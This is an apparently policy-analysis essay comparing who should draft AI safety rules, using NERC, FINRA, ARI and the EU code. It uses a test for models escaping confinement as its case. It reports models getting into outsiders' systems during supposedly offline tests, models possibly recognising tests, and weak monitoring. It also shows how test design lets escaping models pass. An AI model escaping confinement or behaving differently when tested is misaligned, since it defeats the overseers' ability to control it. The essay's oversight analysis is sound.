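AI also changes faster than the power grid. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5 in about 13 months, whereas the quickest of NERC's five recent standards took 20 months from FERC's order to approval. Electrical transformers stay in service for decades, so an old standard still fits most of the equipment it covers. An AI test can become outdated much sooner. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's latest safety disclosures, notes that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had "saturated," meaning that models now score too close to the top for the results to be very informative.

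A blackout is obvious within minutes, but some AI failures stay hidden for months, even from the company responsible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outsiders' real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The post also reports that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

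NERC's standards improved most after disasters that everyone could see. If the evidence of an AI failure is in a company's own logs, a regulator that can't read them may never learn that it should order a new rule.

Utilities share a network, so one company's mistake can damage another's equipment, whereas an AI developer's mistake would mostly damage its rivals' reputations. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that AI developers have another reason to watch one another, because each finds some rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do, and so some company will always gain from enforcing any given rule. That may well produce vigorous enforcement, but it is a weaker reason to expect strict drafting, because each company would push for the rules that cost it least.

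Grid engineers can also measure most of what their standards require. They express a line's rating in megawatts, and when FERC's staff doubted an equation in the tree-clearance standard, the staff could pay a government laboratory to check it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an AI break-in, thinks the industry lacks even the basis for a discussion of standards, because companies have no shared picture of the current risk, what each is doing about it, or how well those efforts work.

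### How hard it is to judge a safeguard

For example, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this." Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one person's missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

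Anthropic's next report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined its treatment of misalignment, the danger that a model will act on goals its developers did not intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They wrote the review for METR, working only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

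Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic believed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

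Anthropic would have met a requirement that a developer's safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe low in July, because the risk was low, even if its safeguards had little to do with that. Weak safeguards would begin to matter only with a more capable model, and until then a regulator would get no warning from this requirement. It would be better to require tests of the safeguards themselves. For example, the developer could plant attempts at sabotage and show that its monitors catch a certain share of them. Somebody would need the expertise to choose that share and to plant realistic attempts.

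Better access does not remove the difficulty. For two further assessments in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't check METR's reading of it.

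A regulator reviewing an industry draft would face the same uncertainty as the developers, with less access and probably fewer specialists. If the law also required it to give "due weight" to the developers' expertise, as FERC must with NERC's, the regulator would have trouble justifying a remand.

### A test case: models that only the developer uses

Developers often use new models internally before releasing them. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, but the company designed and carries out that review itself. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticized Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for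 flexibility.

Suppose a new rule requires an evaluation before a developer lets its engineers use a new model on the company's network. The developer must test whether the model breaks out of the machines it is allowed to use. If the model fails, the mitigation requirement is to confine it to isolated machines and have a person approve anything it sends out. The rule's strictness depends on how many employees can use the model before the duty applies, how many times the developer must run the test, how many escapes count as failure, and how long the confinement lasts.

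### Developers draft, and an agency approves or remands

In 2024, Christopher Covino proposed a NERC-like body for AI in an article for CEPA, a policy research center. Developers would write and enforce the standards, and a government agency would approve them and request new ones. He argued for this mainly on political grounds. He expected Republicans and industry lobbyists to block a conventional regulator, but noted that Republicans had sponsored a bill to create a similar body for water utilities' cybersecurity, with the water industry's support. He thought AI developers might eventually accept self-regulation as the "lesser of two evils."

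Covino conceded that critics would have valid concerns about capture and lax standards. He wanted Congress to address those concerns with strong oversight by a technically competent agency and a role for civil society. The political argument has since weakened, because three states have passed safety laws and the leading developers have asked for a federal one.

In the test case, the developers might agree to test any model before "widespread" internal use but leave the word undefined. A company could then give an untested model to several hundred engineers and describe this as a trial. The agency could remand the draft, but with no rule in place, that would leave every internal model untested. So it would probably approve the draft and order NERC's counterpart to fix the wording. FERC did this with "widespread instability" in the physical security standard, and the corrected version took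 another eight months, even though this was one of FERC's easier requests.

The required safeguards would probably be weaker than the test. Confining a model to isolated machines slows the company's own research, so the drafters have a strong reason to require only "appropriate" measures when a model fails the test. The agency could direct them to be more specific, but it could not choose the measures itself, and the companies would vote on the revised draft.

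### Developers draft, and the agency can write the rule itself

Thomas would let the supervising agency ask for a rule on a named subject by a statutory deadline, and impose its own rule if the industry body didn't respond adequately. His proposal combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. His claim that FERC can't impose consequences for an inadequate response is not quite right, since FERC can fine NERC or revoke its certification. But his underlying point holds, because neither penalty would put a better standard into force.

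The SEC's power dates mostly from 1975. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, recounts in a Cato Institute article that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, had wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped it would never be used. Experience then exposed gaps in the stock exchanges' self-regulation, Frazier writes. According to Thomas, the SEC rarely edits a rule, though the threat of doing so may be enough.

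In the test case, the agency could strike the word "widespread" itself, after taking public comment and giving its reasons. It could also replace "appropriate measures" with confinement to isolated machines. But the threat of a rewrite works only if the agency is able to write the rule, as the nine-firm example showed. An agency with no staff who know how to test for an escape would have to accept more or less the draft it received. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor around the part of CAISI that already tests models.

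He would also have technical staff write the rules, with help from specialists on loan from the companies, and a board vote on them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. With seven independent governors and five from industry, the independents could pass the internal-use rule without any industry votes, which is impossible in NERC's ballot if the industry's segments vote together against it.

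The weak point in Thomas's plan is how the independent governors are chosen. A candidate needs votes from a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule also lets three of the five industry governors block anyone who seems likely to vote for expensive safeguards. The independents may therefore be less strict than one would expect from their number. The law could fix this by having the agency or another public body choose them.

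Thomas would also have the supervisor, rather than the industry body, decide which companies the rules cover. NERC's handling of data centers supports him. After receiving comments on its proposal, NERC raised its size thresholds, which left some sites outside the rules altogether.

### The regulator drafts

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* rejects letting industry draft the requirements. A federal regulator would instead set minimum standards for every covered company's safety framework. Developers would contribute information, but "input is different from authorship." The plan covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

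Each developer would still write its own framework, explaining how it tests for each danger and which results would require it to act. Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was adequate. Private evaluators might later take over some of the compliance checks, but ARI would never let them judge adequacy, which it treats as a question of public policy.

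The blueprint applies to internal use as well as public release. In the test case, the regulator could require a developer to test a model before any employee outside the testing team uses it. If the model failed and the company claimed its usual monitoring was a sufficient safeguard, the regulator would not have to prove otherwise to keep the model switched off. ARI wants further development or deployment to stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute.

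That gives the developer a reason to produce evidence quickly, whereas a company that benefits from the old rule gains by delaying. But an examiner who wrongly doubted a good safeguard could hold up months of research, so the plan needs a fast way to resolve disputes. For emergencies that the standards don't cover, ARI would let senior officials order a halt that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.

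ARI's other distinctive idea is that safety margins could rise but never fall, although the regulator could still relax technical requirements. For example, the first standard might require a person to approve every message a confined model sends out. If researchers later showed that an automated monitor catches just as many dangerous messages, the regulator could drop that requirement, but it could not do so merely because the companies found human approval slow.

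This would have prevented some of the retreats in the companies' own frameworks, but it requires the regulator to compare margins over time. If this year's test differs from last year's, nobody may be able to tell whether the margin has fallen. A regulator that knows it can never reverse a strict standard may also start with a weak one.

The regulator would raise the minimum requirement when a developer showed that a stronger measure works. A company might therefore keep quiet about a good safeguard to avoid making it compulsory. But a company that could afford the safeguard more easily than its rivals would have an incentive to show that it works.

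### Independent experts draft

The EU's code of practice is the main example of this approach. Outside scientists would probably balance safety and speed differently than developers would. Cotra points out that the scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than developers from going faster.

However, they need to know what happens inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot gave one group of outsiders a view of several companies at once. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

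Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that METR shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

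METR doesn't seem to be a captured reviewer, since it has repeatedly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. But Gyges is right about authority. An expert who needs a company's permission to see its models has to think about keeping that permission, and companies could refuse it to a harsher critic. Experts would be much better placed to draft rules if the law gave them access and companies could not choose them.

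In the test case, experts who had watched models try to escape at four companies could probably design a better test than any one developer. They might also see that a safeguard one company calls impractical is routine at another. But the EU's experts did not write the second half of the rule. They let each signatory set its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could run the same test, get the same result, and reach different decisions about using the model.

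| Arrangement | Who writes the escape test | Who decides how many escapes are too many | What happens if the rule is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body like NERC (CEPA) | Developers | Developers, subject to approval | The agency remands it or orders changes |
| Industry body with a backstop (Thomas) | The body's technical staff | A board with an independent majority, subject to approval | The agency edits it or writes its own |
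| Regulator drafts (ARI) | Each developer, within federal standards; examiners also run tests | The regulator | The regulator raises the minimum in the next cycle |
| Independent experts (EU code) | Each signatory, following the code | Each signatory | The Commission can challenge a framework under the AI Act |

### What the courts allow

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US law, Congress may let a private body help a regulator only if the body remains subordinate to the regulator. Thomas takes this to mean that the body's rules can't bind anyone until the government approves them. He adds that some courts have suggested the regulator must also be able to edit them.

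The clearest ruling of that kind concerned horse racing. In 2020 Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission, to write rules on doping and track safety. The commission could approve or reject the rules but had little power to change them. In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck the law down for that reason, and within weeks Congress let the commission amend the rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, while two other appeals courts sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions back for reconsideration.

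FERC can't edit NERC's standards either, although its directives give it more influence over drafts than the Trade Commission originally had. An AI law copied from section 215 might therefore face a court challenge that it would survive if the regulator could amend the standards. That power would also make the rules stricter.

A private body may also need government review before it can impose a severe penalty. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, as Frazier notes, and the court based it on the severity of expulsion, because a brokerage can hardly do business outside FINRA. An AI body that could bar a company from using its most valuable model would have similar power. In the test case, the private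 body could run the escape test and recommend confinement, but a federal official would probably have to confirm the order if the company resisted it.

Critics of FINRA have other constitutional objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA exercises executive power without officers appointed as the Constitution requires. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law student's article, also considers how the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial may limit FINRA. These objections apply especially strongly to Thomas's board, whose members he deliberately protects from removal by the president.

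Frazier thinks the legal fix undermines the reason for self-regulation. Full agency review would bring back the approvals and delays that a private body was supposed to avoid, while light review would let that body exercise public power without public accountability. He would instead divide the work. Private evaluators for each type of risk would develop tests under an agency that already knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum that every evaluator must meet. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a company or block a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

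Frazier admits that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The test case is also hard to classify, because a model that escapes the machines it runs on could be a cybersecurity problem, a biological one, or a sign that the developer is losing control of it. No existing agency has long experience with loss of control. His plan would probably work better for well-defined misuse than for a model's behavior inside the company that built it.

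### Do the two requirements need different drafters?

A developer's engineers may know best how to provoke a model into trying to escape. But that knowledge gives them no special claim to decide whether one escape in a hundred attempts is acceptable, since most of the people who would bear the consequences don't work for the company. This suggests that people with technical knowledge should write the tests and a public body should set the tolerable level of risk.

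The details of a test can change the limit, so the two are hard to keep apart. Suppose the agency requires an escape rate below 1 percent, and developers decide how many attempts to run. A model that escapes exactly 1 percent of the time should fail, but its chance of getting through 20 attempts without an escape is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. By choosing 20 attempts, developers would let most such models pass without changing the agency's written limit.

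The agency could prevent this by specifying the confidence level it requires. If it demanded 95 percent confidence that a model escapes less than once in 1,000 attempts, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts with no escapes. Engineers could still decide what each attempt involved. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, so the agency would also need some way to check for that.

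Mitigation requirements also have a technical part, because engineers have to work out which monitors would catch an escaping model and whether machines meant to be isolated actually are. But requiring the model to stay on those machines until the monitors work is a choice about how much delay to accept for the public's safety.

An AI agency would also have to avoid setting its risk limit by asking developers how much risk they already accept. FERC's survey on footnote b led to a limit that matched the largest power cut that utilities had already planned.

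The agency should probably decide which models need testing, how much risk is acceptable, how certain the evidence must be, and what a company has to stop doing after a failure. An industry-funded body with its own technical staff could write the tests and update them as models change. The agency would still need the power to amend those tests, because a weak test can pass a model that exceeds the risk limit. It would also need enough specialists to recognize weak tests.

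### Are agencies too slow, underpaid and political?

These are good objections to having an agency write all the requirements. Frazier adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluation system more than one run solely by the US government (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). He considers the case for delegation serious but incomplete.

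Industry drafting has not been much faster, given that NERC took four years to file its first answer on footnote b. But an agency that has to publish each proposal and answer comments probably couldn't revise a test every quarter, as Hassabis wants the standards body to do. The agency wouldn't have to if it set the limits and left the tests to a faster body. A limit on how often a model may escape should go out of date more slowly than a particular test that prompts it to try.

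Pay is harder to fix. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. The Interior Department had the same trouble with pay when it regulated offshore drilling. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. At Thomas's figure, a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million a year, which is the least a company would have to spend on training to fall under ARI's plan. The industry could therefore easily pay for good regulators, and the obstacle is mainly what Congress will allow. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power.

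The agency would still have to employ some of the specialists itself, or it could not tell a good draft from a bad one.

The political objection has become more serious. According to Thomas, presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will follow the party in power. He relies on the industry body's board for independence. He would let the agency edit standards only on subjects assigned to the body, and would require public comment, stated reasons and court review. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 give developers good reason to want such limits.

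An administration can also do harm by being too lenient. A private board might resist pressure to drop a strict rule, but this one would include the companies that had to follow the rule. ARI's ban on lowering safety margins would offer more protection if Congress put it in the statute, because an agency could not repeal it. Neither the board nor the ban would make a reluctant agency write a rule. Given FERC's long inaction on cold weather, an AI law would need deadlines for the agency as well as for the drafters.
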